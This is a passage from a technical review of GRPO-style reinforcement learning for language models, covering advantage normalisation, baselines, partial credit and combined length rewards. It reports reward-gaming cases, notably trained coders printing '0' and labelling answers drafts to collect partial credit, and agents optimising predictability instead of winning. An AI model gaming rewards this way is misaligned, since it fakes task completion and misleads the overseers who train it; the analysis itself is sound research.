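The last two columns give the strength of the whole group's update. Write g₊ for the average of ∇log π over the correct outputs and g₋ for its average over the wrong ones. Before clipping and any division by length, adding up the group's contributions gives

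with division by σ: σ (g₊ − g₋)
without it: σ² (g₊ − g₋).

Both versions move the policy towards its average success and away from its average failure, and the number of successes determines only how strongly. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. The contributions of a group's outputs spanned only about two effective directions, whether the group had two, four or eight. Larger groups still learned faster, which they attribute to a better estimate of g₊ − g₋.

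If all the outputs are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The advantage formula then gives 0/0, which Vojnovic and Yun set to zero. With every advantage at zero, the rewards produce no update, although a KL penalty can still change the policy. If the policy solves a prompt half the time, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight outputs are all correct or all wrong. At a success rate of 0.1 the figure is 43 per cent, and at 0.01 it is 92 per cent, so the model learns nothing from the rewards for most of the computing time spent on a very hard prompt.

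When rewards aren't just pass or fail, dividing by the group's standard deviation discards the absolute size of the differences between scores. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, exactly as scores of 0 and 1 would. A scoring error slightly larger than 0.01 could reverse them. If seven outputs score 0.50 and one scores 0.51, the last gets +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct answer of the eight.

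### Dividing by the deviation changes the objective

The proof that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged covers subtraction but not division. Vojnovic and Yun show that if GRPO only subtracted the mean, it would maximise the ordinary expected reward, scaled by 1 − 1/G. If it also divides by σ, then in the limit of large groups it maximises the gain in expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the current policy's rewards on that prompt.

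For pass/fail rewards, the expected reward is the success rate p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The expected update for one prompt is then

∇p / √(p(1 − p)),

which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. With large groups, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts instead of the average success rate. An increase in p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.020 to this objective, while an increase from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.083, about four times as much. The function is symmetric, so an increase from 0.98 to 0.99 also adds 0.083. It is therefore only half right to say that the division favours hard prompts, because it favours nearly solved ones equally.

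Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt. They differ in which prompts they favour when the model cannot solve them all, or when training stops early.

Groups of eight are far from this limit, and we can work out the actual weight from the formulas above. The expected value of g₊ is ∇p/p, and that of g₋ is −∇p/(1 − p), so their difference is ∇p/(p(1 − p)) on average. The expected update is this gradient times the average σ (or σ² without the division), counting unanimous groups as zero. That gives the following multiples of ∇p:

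| Success rate | Mean only, G = 8 | Divided by σ, G = 2 | Divided by σ, G = 8 | Divided by σ, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 1 | 2.61 | 10.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 1 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

With a group size G of eight, dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 about 25 per cent more weight than one with a rate of 0.5. The difference approaches 67 per cent as groups get larger. A prompt's weight cannot exceed √(G − 1), which is the advantage of a success when every other output in the group fails. With groups of two and pass/fail rewards, GRPO does not reweight prompts and maximises the plain success rate.

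If the rewards are graded, dividing by the standard deviation σ can even reverse the direction of an output's update within a single prompt. In the earlier example, the policy produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose A's reward is still 9 and C's is still 6, but B's is now 8.9. The expected reward is 8.37, so B is above average by 0.53, and subtracting the mean alone would raise its logit. With the division, in groups of two, B's advantage is +1 whenever the other output is C and −1 whenever it is A. Its average advantage is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the expected update lowers its logit. Vojnovic and Yun note that GRPO uses only the ranking of the rewards in groups of two, and B is paired with A more often than with C. With very large groups, σ hardly varies from one group to the next, so the direction again depends on whether the reward is above the mean.

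The division also weakens the KL penalty's limit on how strongly the policy responds to small differences in reward. Vojnovic and Yun calculated, leaving clipping aside, where the policy settles once the rewards and the penalty balance. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often, and one scores 0.01 higher than the other. With large groups and a penalty strength of 0.04, which they cite as the default in Hugging Face's TRL software library, the policy ends up giving the better answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing the division from their equation lowers this to about 56 per cent. If the scores differ by 1 instead of 0.01, the figure without the division rises to 98 per cent, while the figure with it doesn't change.

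A developer might still want the division, for example if a reward model's scores vary more on some prompts than on others for no good reason. But the developer is then deciding how much each prompt should count, which goes beyond reducing noise.

### Dr. GRPO

In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes two of GRPO's divisors. Its advantage is r_i − r̄, without division by the standard deviation, and it does not divide an output's contribution by the output's length. According to Fontana and colleagues' comparison, the version of GRPO used for DeepSeek-V3.2 also omits the standard deviation but keeps the division by length. At least six of the ten versions they compare still divide by the standard deviation.

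The length divisor creates a separate distortion. Suppose a group has one correct output of 100 tokens and one wrong output of 1,000 tokens, with advantages of +1 and −1. Dividing by length gives each token of the correct output a weight of +0.01 and each token of the wrong one −0.001. If both outputs open with the same sentence, each token in that sentence gets a net weight of +0.009, although the sentence does not distinguish the correct output from the wrong one. If the lengths were swapped, each of those tokens would get −0.009. Without the length divisor, the two contributions cancel because the advantages sum to zero.

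Fontana and colleagues proved that the update to a shared opening depends on the weights in this way. They concluded that short outputs with positive advantages have disproportionate influence, which encourages the model to write shorter outputs. Wrong outputs have the opposite effect, because a long one is penalized less per token than a short one.

Yang and colleagues credit Dr. GRPO with showing that such normalisation choices can substantially affect training stability and final reasoning performance. But GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in both divisors, so a direct comparison alone can't show how much of a difference comes from the standard deviation, σ. We also can't assume that AdamW makes dividing by σ harmless, because AdamW cancels a factor common to all prompts, and σ varies between prompts.

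### Is the group average a biased baseline?

Yang and colleagues argue that GRPO's baseline is systematically wrong in the groups that produce an update. Suppose the policy solves a prompt with probability 0.1 and the program draws groups of eight. Over all groups, the mean reward averages 0.1, as it should. But 43 per cent of the groups contain no correct output and produce no update. Their mean is 0, so the remaining groups must average 0.1/0.57, or about 0.176. In general, the average baseline in groups with mixed results is

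(p − p^G) / (1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G).

The average baseline is above the success rate p when p is below one half, and below p when p is above one half. The error is small unless p is extreme. It is zero at p = 0.5 and about 0.006 at p = 0.4, but at p = 0.9 the average baseline is 0.824, an error of 0.076.

From this they conclude that GRPO gives too little credit to correct answers on hard prompts and too small a penalty to wrong answers on easy ones. They also state that the baseline is unbiased if unanimous groups are counted, and this caveat matters a great deal. Their own formulas give these averages for p = 0.1 and G = 8, before any division by σ:

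| Output | Reward minus p | Average advantage in mixed groups | Average advantage in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.9 | +0.7875 | +0.7875 |
| Wrong | −0.1 | −0.168 | −0.0875 |

A correct output gets 0.7875 instead of 0.9. The reduction is almost exactly the factor (G − 1)/G, here 7/8, that comes from including an output's own reward in the mean. Leaving out unanimous groups has almost no effect, because a correct output's group is unanimous only if the other seven outputs are also correct, which has a chance of one in ten million. Wrong outputs are penalized too much in mixed groups and not at all in unanimous ones, which averages to 7/8 of the proper penalty over all groups. The factor is the same for easy and hard prompts, and a leave-one-out baseline removes it.

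Discarding unanimous groups doesn't change this, because they contribute nothing. If the program replaces them with groups from other prompts, all expected contributions grow by the same factor. The relative weights of prompts change only if the program keeps sampling new groups for the same prompt until it gets a mixed one. The multiple of ∇p then rises to 1.54 for a success rate of 0.1 but stays at 0.88 for a rate of 0.5, so the harder prompt gets more weight than the other one instead of less.

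Dividing by σ makes their claim stronger. With the exact mean and deviation, a correct output at p = 0.1 would have an advantage of 3, but in groups of eight it averages 2.09. The shortfall is 30 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent at p = 0.5, so with this division it depends on difficulty. But the exact values correspond to the arcsine objective. Relative to the plain success rate, GRPO with groups of eight already gives the prompt at p = 0.1 25 per cent more weight than the one at p = 0.5. Whether correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit therefore depends on which objective the developer wants.

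Yang and colleagues also looked for the error in practice. From each of two mathematics datasets, they picked 50 prompts that a model had solved in exactly one of eight attempts, then sampled 128 attempts for each. The success rate was below one in eight for 24 prompts from one dataset and 15 from the other, so the group of eight had set the baseline too high for those prompts. It had not done so for the other 26 and 35, so this check is clearer evidence that small groups are noisy than that they are consistently biased.

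### Adding weight to hard prompts

Their remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate C of the model's accuracy across recent batches. If a group's success rate r̄ is below C, HA-DW treats the prompt as hard and multiplies the advantages of correct outputs by exp(|r̄ − C|) and those of wrong outputs by exp(−|r̄ − C|). For easy prompts it does the reverse. It also multiplies every advantage by a constant, λ. If C is 0.5 and one output in eight is correct, then before λ is applied, the correct output's advantage grows by 45 per cent and the wrong outputs' advantages shrink by 31 per cent.

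HA-DW improved the average score in every combination Yang and colleagues tested, across three models and three group-based methods. The gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points on mathematics and from 1.6 to 3.4 on programming. With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 to 48.7. Most of this gain remained when both methods were limited to the same total number of generated tokens (46.5 without HA-DW, 48.0 with it). The gains on individual benchmarks persisted over five runs. On one benchmark sorted by difficulty, the two methods scored about the same on easy and medium problems, but HA-DW scored 3.4 points higher on hard ones.

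The improvement looks real, but it probably isn't due mainly to removing the bias. Yang and colleagues also trained the same model with groups of 16 and no reweighting. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1, using groups of 16 cuts the error in the average baseline of mixed groups by 70 per cent, from 0.076 to 0.023. The average score rose only from 46.5 to 47.0. If the bias were the main obstacle, we would expect a larger gain.

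A simpler explanation is that HA-DW changes how much each prompt counts. With pass/fail rewards, any scheme that strengthens correct outputs and weakens wrong ones moves the policy along ∇p on average. The multipliers can therefore change only the size of each prompt's expected contribution. Giving hard prompts more weight would explain why the gains appeared on hard problems.

The average score also varied with λ, from 46.5 at λ = 0.5 to 48.7 at 1.3 and 47.3 at 2.0. This variation was as large as HA-DW's gain over GRPO. Since λ multiplies all advantages equally and these runs had no KL penalty, AdamW should have cancelled most of the effect of λ. The runs also clipped the gradient norm, which may be why the scale mattered.

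Giving hard prompts extra weight also makes training depend more on a reliable checker. When Yang and colleagues reversed the rewards on some of the hard prompts, HA-DW's average fell to 44.1 and GRPO's to 43.5, reducing HA-DW's lead from 2.2 points to 0.6.

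## When every output is poor, should the best of them be strengthened?

When a checker can only pass or fail an output, GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every output fails. With graded rewards, failed outputs can have different scores. GRPO then gives a positive advantage to every failed output above the group mean, so training makes some failed outputs more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault.

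### The argument that it is a flaw

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a failed output should never get a positive advantage. They trained language models as verifiers, which read a question and two proposed answers and rate how likely each answer is to be correct. The reward depends on the gap between the two ratings. It is positive if the verifier clearly prefers the correct answer, and it becomes more negative the more strongly the verifier prefers the wrong one.

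In one of their examples, the verifier preferred the wrong answer by a modest margin and got a reward of −1. The group's mean reward was −1.125, which is what seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would give. The output's advantage was −1 − (−1.125) = +0.125, so GRPO made the wrong verdict more likely. They say such cases are common early in training and on difficult tasks, when most outputs fail and the group mean is strongly negative.

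Garg and colleagues also object that a mean of so few rewards is noisy. In about half of groups, the mean falls below the policy's expected reward, which inflates every advantage in the group. They accept that these errors average to zero, but they think inflated advantages do more harm than deflated ones because they make the policy converge too early on outputs that are already likely.

Their remedy, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), puts a floor under the baseline:

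b = max(c, r̄),

where r̄ is the group mean and c is the lowest reward that counts as correct. In the example c is 0, so the wrong verdict gets an advantage of −1 instead of +0.125. Once the group mean rises above c, CoRPO uses the mean as GRPO does, and correct outputs compete with each other. They also tested a simpler version that always uses c as the baseline.

### The argument that it is correct

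Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, defend the opposite view. RLP is a method for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The model writes a short thought before it predicts the next token of a document, and the reward for the thought is

log p(next token | text and thought) − log p̄(next token | text),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. A negative reward means that the model predicted the token less well with the thought than the copy did without one. The program samples several thoughts for the same text, usually 16, and subtracts a leave-one-out baseline from each reward. If all the thoughts are harmful, the least harmful ones still get positive advantages.

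Their defence starts from the expected reward J. A thought's advantage, averaged over the other thoughts the policy could have drawn, is r − J, so the expected update is the exact gradient of J. The policy has to write some thought, so if every reward is negative, the only way to raise J is to move probability from worse thoughts to less bad ones.

They illustrate this with four thoughts that start with equal probability. Each thought's advantage is 4/3 times the difference between its reward and the mean reward of −0.55. The update multiplies each thought's probability by exp(0.5 × advantage), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

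| Thought | Reward | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | −0.333 | 0.25 | 0.210 |
| 2 | −0.60 | −0.067 | 0.25 | 0.240 |
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.067 | 0.25 | 0.257 |
| 4 | −0.30 | +0.333 | 0.25 | 0.293 |

J rises from −0.550 to −0.528, even though the policy now writes two harmful thoughts more often.

The example continues for two more rounds, and J reaches −0.224. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues also change the rewards between rounds, raising the fourth thought's from −0.30 to −0.10 and then to +0.05, and the third's from −0.50 to −0.35 and then to −0.20. These assumed improvements account for about 59 per cent of the total rise in J. If the rewards had stayed at their original values, J would have reached only about −0.487 after three rounds, and it could never have risen above −0.30, the reward of the best thought.

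They expect the rewards to improve because the same network writes the thought and predicts the token. That may happen, but their update changes how likely the model is to write a thought and treats the reward as a constant, so any improvement in prediction after the thought has to come indirectly through shared parameters.

The sign of the reward, which makes the example look paradoxical, has no effect in RLP. The no-thought prediction is the same for every thought about a given token, so subtracting the group's baseline removes it. Hatamizadeh and colleagues write that the no-thought prediction prevents artificial reward inflation, and they report that accuracy peaks when the copy updates at a particular rate. But according to their own algorithm, the rate cannot affect training. Average accuracy ranged from 38.8 to 39.5 per cent across the rates, so the differences must come from chance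 or from something else in the runs.

In the paper's experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 36.0 per cent on mathematics and science benchmarks after RLP, against 30.9 per cent after ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. Positive advantages for harmful thoughts evidently didn't prevent learning, although this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

### A threshold is another baseline

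A fixed correctness threshold doesn't depend on the output, so like any other such baseline it leaves the expected update unchanged.

We can check this with the four thoughts and a threshold of 0, treating each thought as having its own logit. Every advantage is now negative, and drawing the fourth thought always lowers its logit. With a learning rate of 1, its logit changes as follows:

| Thought drawn | Change to thought 4's logit, baseline −0.55 | Change to thought 4's logit, threshold 0 |
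|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.0625 | +0.2000 |
| 2 | +0.0125 | +0.1500 |
| 3 | −0.0125 | +0.1250 |
| 4 | +0.1875 | −0.2250 |
| Average | +0.0625 | +0.0625 |

The threshold prevents any failed output from getting a positive advantage, but training still makes the least bad failure more likely on average. This happens when the policy samples the other three thoughts, because lowering their probability raises the probability of the fourth.

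CoRPO departs slightly from this result because its baseline is sometimes the group mean, which includes the output's own reward. Let f(r) be the advantage CoRPO gives an output with reward r, averaged over the other outputs the policy could have drawn with it. Increasing r by 1 raises the baseline by at most 1/G, where G is the group size, so f(r) rises by between (G − 1)/G and 1. On average, CoRPO trains the policy as plain REINFORCE would with f(r) in place of r. With groups of eight, replacing r with f(r) shrinks the gap between any two rewards by at most one eighth and never changes their order. The expected update therefore still pushes up the probability of a failed output whose reward is well above the policy's average.

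This calculation assumes one gradient step per batch and no division by the group's standard deviation. With the division, the threshold no longer cancels exactly, because the standard deviation depends on the sampled outputs.

If CoRPO helps, almost all of the benefit must therefore come from something other than the average direction of the update. It could come from groups that GRPO would ignore, from how individual noisy steps add up, or from a change in step size.

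When every output in a group fails with the same score, GRPO makes no update, while a threshold above that score pushes down the probability of every output. Suppose correct outputs score +1, wrong ones score −1, and the policy succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With groups of eight and a threshold of 0, the groups without a success supply 0.93∇p of the expected update, where ∇p is the gradient of the success rate. But the total rises only from 1.75∇p with the group mean to 2∇p with the threshold, because groups with mixed results supply less. The threshold mostly moves expected signal from a few informative groups to many uninformative ones.

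The threshold also makes each step noisier. In the four-thought example, reaching the same precision by averaging would take about 15 times as many draws with a threshold of 0 as with a baseline of −0.55. Steps with the threshold lower the probability of the failures that the policy has just drawn and spread it over all other outputs, including ones it hasn't tried. Steps with the mean directly raise the probability of the better failures in the group. Over a limited number of steps, the two baselines could therefore lead to different policies.

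Garg and colleagues compared the probabilities of correct solutions before and after training. They found that GRPO mainly raised the probabilities of solutions that were already likely, while CoRPO raised likely and unlikely ones about equally.

### The CoRPO experiment

They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to judge pairs of programs in which one was correct and one was wrong. They then tested it on 196 similar pairs, 98 pairs in which both programs were correct or both were wrong, and 157 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. The scores are percentages, and the subset sizes in the second column are the ones that fit both the percentages and the totals.

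| Test | Items | GRPO | Fixed threshold | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, first answer correct | 101 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| Code, second answer correct | 95 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 86.3 |
| Code, both wrong | 50 | 50.0 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| Code, both correct | 48 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics, first answer correct | 87 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mathematics, second answer correct | 70 | 81.4 | 87.1 | 81.4 |

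GRPO did slightly better on the task it was trained for, with 170 of 196 items correct against 166 for both the fixed threshold and CoRPO. On an unfamiliar kind of code pair, GRPO solved 68 of 98, against 77 with the fixed threshold and 74 with CoRPO. On mathematics, GRPO solved 126 of 157, against 131 with the fixed threshold and 128 with CoRPO. Garg and colleagues conclude that the threshold produces a more general sense of correctness. The scores favor that conclusion, but the largest gap, 77 against 68, is only about one and a half standard errors if we treat the two results as independent.

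The scores are also pass@16, which counts an item as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct. A verifier that changes its verdict from attempt to attempt has many chances to be right, so the measure favours variety over reliability. A CoRPO model with the same overall pass@16 scores as the one in the table (85, 76 and 82 per cent on the three sets) was right on only 37, 32 and 50 per cent of single attempts. These lower figures matter more to someone who relies on a verifier's first verdict.

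Other training choices mattered as much as the baseline. Replacing a ten-step rating scale with a four-step one raised CoRPO's single-attempt accuracy on the training task from 37 to 56 per cent. Turning off weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters, raised pass@16 on that task from 83 to 89 per cent. Garg and colleagues say they had not tuned the training settings for CoRPO's smaller advantages, so step size may explain some of the differences.

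Groups in which every output failed probably don't explain CoRPO's results. When Garg and colleagues removed the easiest and hardest prompts from the training data, pass@16 rose slightly, from 83, 79 and 82 per cent to 84, 82 and 83 per cent. They read this as evidence that CoRPO can cope with such groups. But if the model learned much from them, we would expect removing the hardest prompts to lower pass@16. A revised version of the paper also reports better transfer from code to mathematics and from mathematics to code in runs that discarded every group whose rewards were all equal.

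Their worry about the rewards is harder to dismiss. In their example, a wrong verdict scored −1 instead of −2 because the verifier was less confident in it. GRPO strengthened that output even though it was no closer to the right verdict. If reward differences between failures carry little information about correctness, training on them may teach the model to hedge or fit noise. A threshold doesn't solve this, because the expected update still depends on those differences. A developer who wants to ignore them has to give all failures the same reward.

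### How a rising average can stall

The defence of relative advantages shows that the expected reward rises, at least with small steps and exact gradients. It doesn't show that the policy soon finds the best output, and the equation that Hatamizadeh and colleagues use makes this gap easy to miss. They describe training with the replicator equation,

dπ(c)/dτ = π(c) (r(c) − J),

in which τ is training time. J then rises at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. This equation describes a natural gradient or an exponentiated update like the one in their example, in which each logit changes in proportion to r − J. The ordinary gradient used in REINFORCE has another factor of π, so each logit changes in proportion to π(r − J), and rare outputs gain very little. The four thoughts start with equal probabilities, so in the first round the extra factor only changes the step size.

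When the outputs have unequal probabilities, the replicator equation raises the best output's probability as long as its reward is above average, but the ordinary gradient can lower it. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre output 30 per cent of the time, and the best output and each of 69 bad outputs 1 per cent of the time. The expected reward is −0.44.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward − J | Ordinary logit gradient |
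|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +1.44 | +0.0144 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | +1.24 | +0.3720 |
| Each bad output | 0.01 | −1 | −0.56 | −0.0056 |

The best output has the largest advantage, but the mediocre output's logit rises 26 times as fast. After a step with a learning rate of 0.1, the best output's probability falls from 1 per cent to about 0.991 per cent, because the mediocre output takes a larger share of the total probability.

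Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that this attraction to a mediocre output can delay training arbitrarily long. Their theorem covers a single prompt and a policy with an independent logit for each output. It assumes exact gradients, so the delay is not caused by unlucky sampling. If the best output is rare enough at the start, its probability keeps falling until the policy almost always produces the mediocre one and the gradient nearly vanishes.

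Suppose that only the best and the mediocre output remain, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, and the policy produces the best one 0.1 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 1, the ordinary gradient takes about 1,250 steps to double that probability, while the exponentiated update takes about four. J rises at every step in both cases, but at first so slowly that a developer watching only the average reward would see a plateau at 0.8 and might take it for the end of training.

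Shang and colleagues compared this with training on a changed reward that gives the mediocre output the minimum score. With the changed reward, the policy moved directly towards the best output. In simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre reward caused a longer delay when the best output was rarer at the start. Runs with sampled gradients showed similar trends.

A fixed correctness threshold would not keep the policy from reaching the mediocre output. With exact gradients, the policy would follow the same path to that output with or without the threshold. The policy avoids the mediocre output only if the developer lowers its reward relative to the others.

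The effect of strengthening a mediocre output also depends on how similar it is to the best output, because a language model's outputs share parameters. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output delays training even more if its features point away from those of the best output, and may then prevent the policy from ever reaching the best output. If the features point in similar directions, strengthening the mediocre output need not hinder training. Strengthening a nearly complete proof may therefore help the model reach a complete one, but strengthening a well-formatted refusal to attempt the proof probably won't.

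### Partial credit in training runs

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit with GRPO and Qwen3-1.7B. Each prompt set two constraints on the response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the response met both. When the model initially met one constraint far more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the starting rates were similar, both rewards tended to work well.

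With some unequal pairs, though, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The starting rates are therefore a warning sign, but they aren't enough to predict which reward will work.

*Agnostics* (2025), which trained models to write code in many programming languages, provides a clearer example of a policy settling on partial credit. A program earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave a wrong result. The reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from full solutions, and the trained models produced fewer complete solutions than a comparison model. They often called their answer a draft and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed "0".

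A program that only prints a fixed string can earn more than a real attempt. It reliably earns 0.2, while a real attempt that succeeds with probability q and crashes with probability e earns q + 0.2(1 − q − e) on average, which is less than 0.2 whenever q is below e/4. If real attempts crash 40 per cent of the time, the fixed-string program earns more on every problem that the model solves less than 10 per cent of the time. GRPO correctly strengthens the output with the higher reward, but on these problems the average reward is higher for giving up than for trying.

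Small rewards for side tasks can do even more damage when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents playing games earned an extra reward for accurate predictions. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent won 17.9 per cent of games without this reward and none with it. Another model won 41 to 49 per cent in three runs without it and 0.7 per cent with it. The success rate was 52.9 per cent when the program subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, and 40.7 per cent when it filtered out groups in which every attempt had failed.

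These two repairs suggest a likely cause. If every attempt in a group loses the game, only the prediction reward differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales even tiny differences up to unit standard deviation. The policy can then learn to make its surroundings predictable instead of learning to win. If only the mean is subtracted, those differences stay small compared with the difference between winning and losing.

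When partial reward rises but a model never succeeds, partial credit has not necessarily done harm. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one deliberately weakened model never gave an exactly correct answer, while its average graded reward climbed to about 0.6. But the same model also scored zero with an all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit had not lowered its success rate. With the graded reward, a second model without that handicap learned to combine partial reasoning steps into new, valid solutions. It slightly outperformed a model that had received extra preparation and levelled off at about 85 per cent.

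Partial credit is most useful when the policy almost never samples a complete success, because an all-or-nothing reward would then leave GRPO with almost no updates. The theorem about mediocre outputs does not cover this problem because it uses exact gradients, which include every output, however rare.

Partial credit can be used early in training and withdrawn later. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with credit for each test passed, then switching to a reward for passing all of them. On programming puzzles that the model initially had a small chance of solving, this produced faster and steadier gains than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout, under which performance sometimes fell.

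Another approach is to design partial credit so that it can't exceed the credit for a full solution. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) compares a model's reasoning with the intermediate results in a reference solution. If each match simply earned credit, a failed attempt that followed the reference could earn more than a correct solution by another route. The method therefore gives full credit for earlier results once the model reaches a later one that makes them unnecessary. If some policy can almost surely solve the problem, the policies that maximise this reward are exactly those that maximise the reward for a correct final answer.

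That guarantee rules out a reward that is higher for failure than for success, as in the example of the program that prints "0", but training can still take a long time to reach a solution. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the best policy is the same whether the mediocre output scores 0.8 or −1, but the ordinary gradient can take far longer to reach it when the score is 0.8.

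## How can a good output be weakened?

A good output can lose probability in two ways. It may score below the other outputs in its group, which makes its advantage negative. Even if its advantage is positive, updates meant for other outputs may lower its probability because those outputs share text or parameters with it.

### Good answers in strong groups

Suppose a reward model scores four answers to a prompt 9, 9, 9 and 7. The mean is 8.5, so the last answer gets an advantage of −1.5 before any division by the standard deviation. If the other three had scored 5, the mean would be 5.5 and the same answer would get +1.5. Maximising the expected reward requires moving probability from the 7 to the 9s in the first group. This does harm only if the gap in scores doesn't reflect a difference the developer cares about.

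An honest "I don't know" can be weakened when the reward measures only correctness. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to anything else, and a group of ten contains four correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.4, so the "I don't know" gets an advantage of −0.4, the same as a wrong answer. Any guess with some chance of being correct has a higher average reward than abstaining, so training pushes the policy to guess. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, also warn that rewarding only correctness can encourage overconfident guessing.

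A developer can discourage bad guesses by giving wrong answers a reward of −w, while correct answers get 1 and abstentions get 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability q then has an average reward of q − w(1 − q), which is better than abstaining only if q is above w/(1 + w). With w = 1, the threshold is one half. A group of six correct answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions has a mean reward of 0.4, so the abstentions still get an advantage of −0.4. The policy should answer in this case, because three quarters of its attempts succeed. If two answers are correct and six are wrong, the mean is −0.4 and the abstentions get an advantage of +0.4. Whether a reward of 0 encourages or discourages abstaining therefore depends on how well the policy does when it tries.

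A reward can also make abstaining too attractive. Pavlenko and colleagues trained models to solve a mathematics problem and then state their confidence q in the solution. They tried adding a logarithmic score for the confidence, log q if the solution was correct and log(1 − q) if it was wrong, to the reward for correctness. The model often ended up refusing to answer and reporting almost no confidence, probably because refusing can earn more than trying. A policy that succeeds with probability p and reports q = p earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, which is negative for p below about 0.65, while refusing earns almost 0. With a squared-error penalty instead, the same policy earns p² on average, so refusing is never better than trying.

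### Correct answers that are too long

Developers often combine correctness with a second reward, such as one for short answers. Suppose a correct output earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every output pays a penalty that grows with its length. Before division by σ, the advantage of a correct output is

share of wrong outputs in the group − (its own penalty − the group's average penalty).

If correct outputs earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and a penalty is then subtracted from each, a correct output can end up with a negative advantage. This happens when its penalty exceeds the group's average penalty by more than the share of wrong outputs in the group. If half the outputs are wrong, the excess must be above 0.5. If every output is correct, any excess is enough, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (σ) can magnify the effect of a tiny excess. In an example from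 *DRPO* (2025), a length penalty changes a correct answer's advantage from +1 to −0.17.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) argues that penalising wrong answers for their length eventually drives the policy to cut its reasoning short if the penalty varies continuously with length. Restricting the penalty to correct answers removes that pressure, but still favours short correct answers over long ones.

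*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when GRPO adds several rewards together before normalising them. In the paper's mathematics runs, an output earned one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a correct answer over the limit and a wrong answer within it both earned 1. GDPO instead normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. Liu and colleagues also tested giving the length point only to outputs that were both within the limit and correct.

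The figures below show the advantages each version assigns in a group of two short correct outputs, one long correct output and one short wrong output. The GDPO figures omit the method's last step, which rescales the advantages across the batch without changing their signs in this example.

| Output | GRPO, length point for any output | GDPO, length point for any output | GRPO, length point only if correct | GDPO, length point only if correct |
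|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each short correct output | +1.00 | +1.15 | +0.90 | +1.58 |
| Long correct output | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| Short wrong output | −1.00 | −1.15 | −1.51 | −2.73 |

The long correct output has a negative advantage in all four columns, so normalising the rewards separately doesn't protect it. The stricter length point helps more, because it at least ranks that output above the wrong one.

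GDPO helps by preserving differences in the size of an output's lead, which GRPO removes when it divides by σ. With GDPO, in a group of two, an output that leads by two points gets twice the advantage of one that leads by one point. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, two outputs are correct and long and the third is wrong and short. All three earn 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Contrary to their claim, GDPO with equal weights gives none either, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero.

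The results of training a 7-billion-parameter model show how much the length point can cost. The figures are percentages on AIME.

| Training | Accuracy | Outputs over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, length point for any output | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, length point for any output | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7 | 12.3 |

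With the simple length reward, both methods made outputs much shorter but less accurate than before training. Halving its weight barely changed how often outputs exceeded the limit. Only GDPO with the stricter reward improved accuracy, but it produced more long answers.

### Protecting the sign, or separating the text

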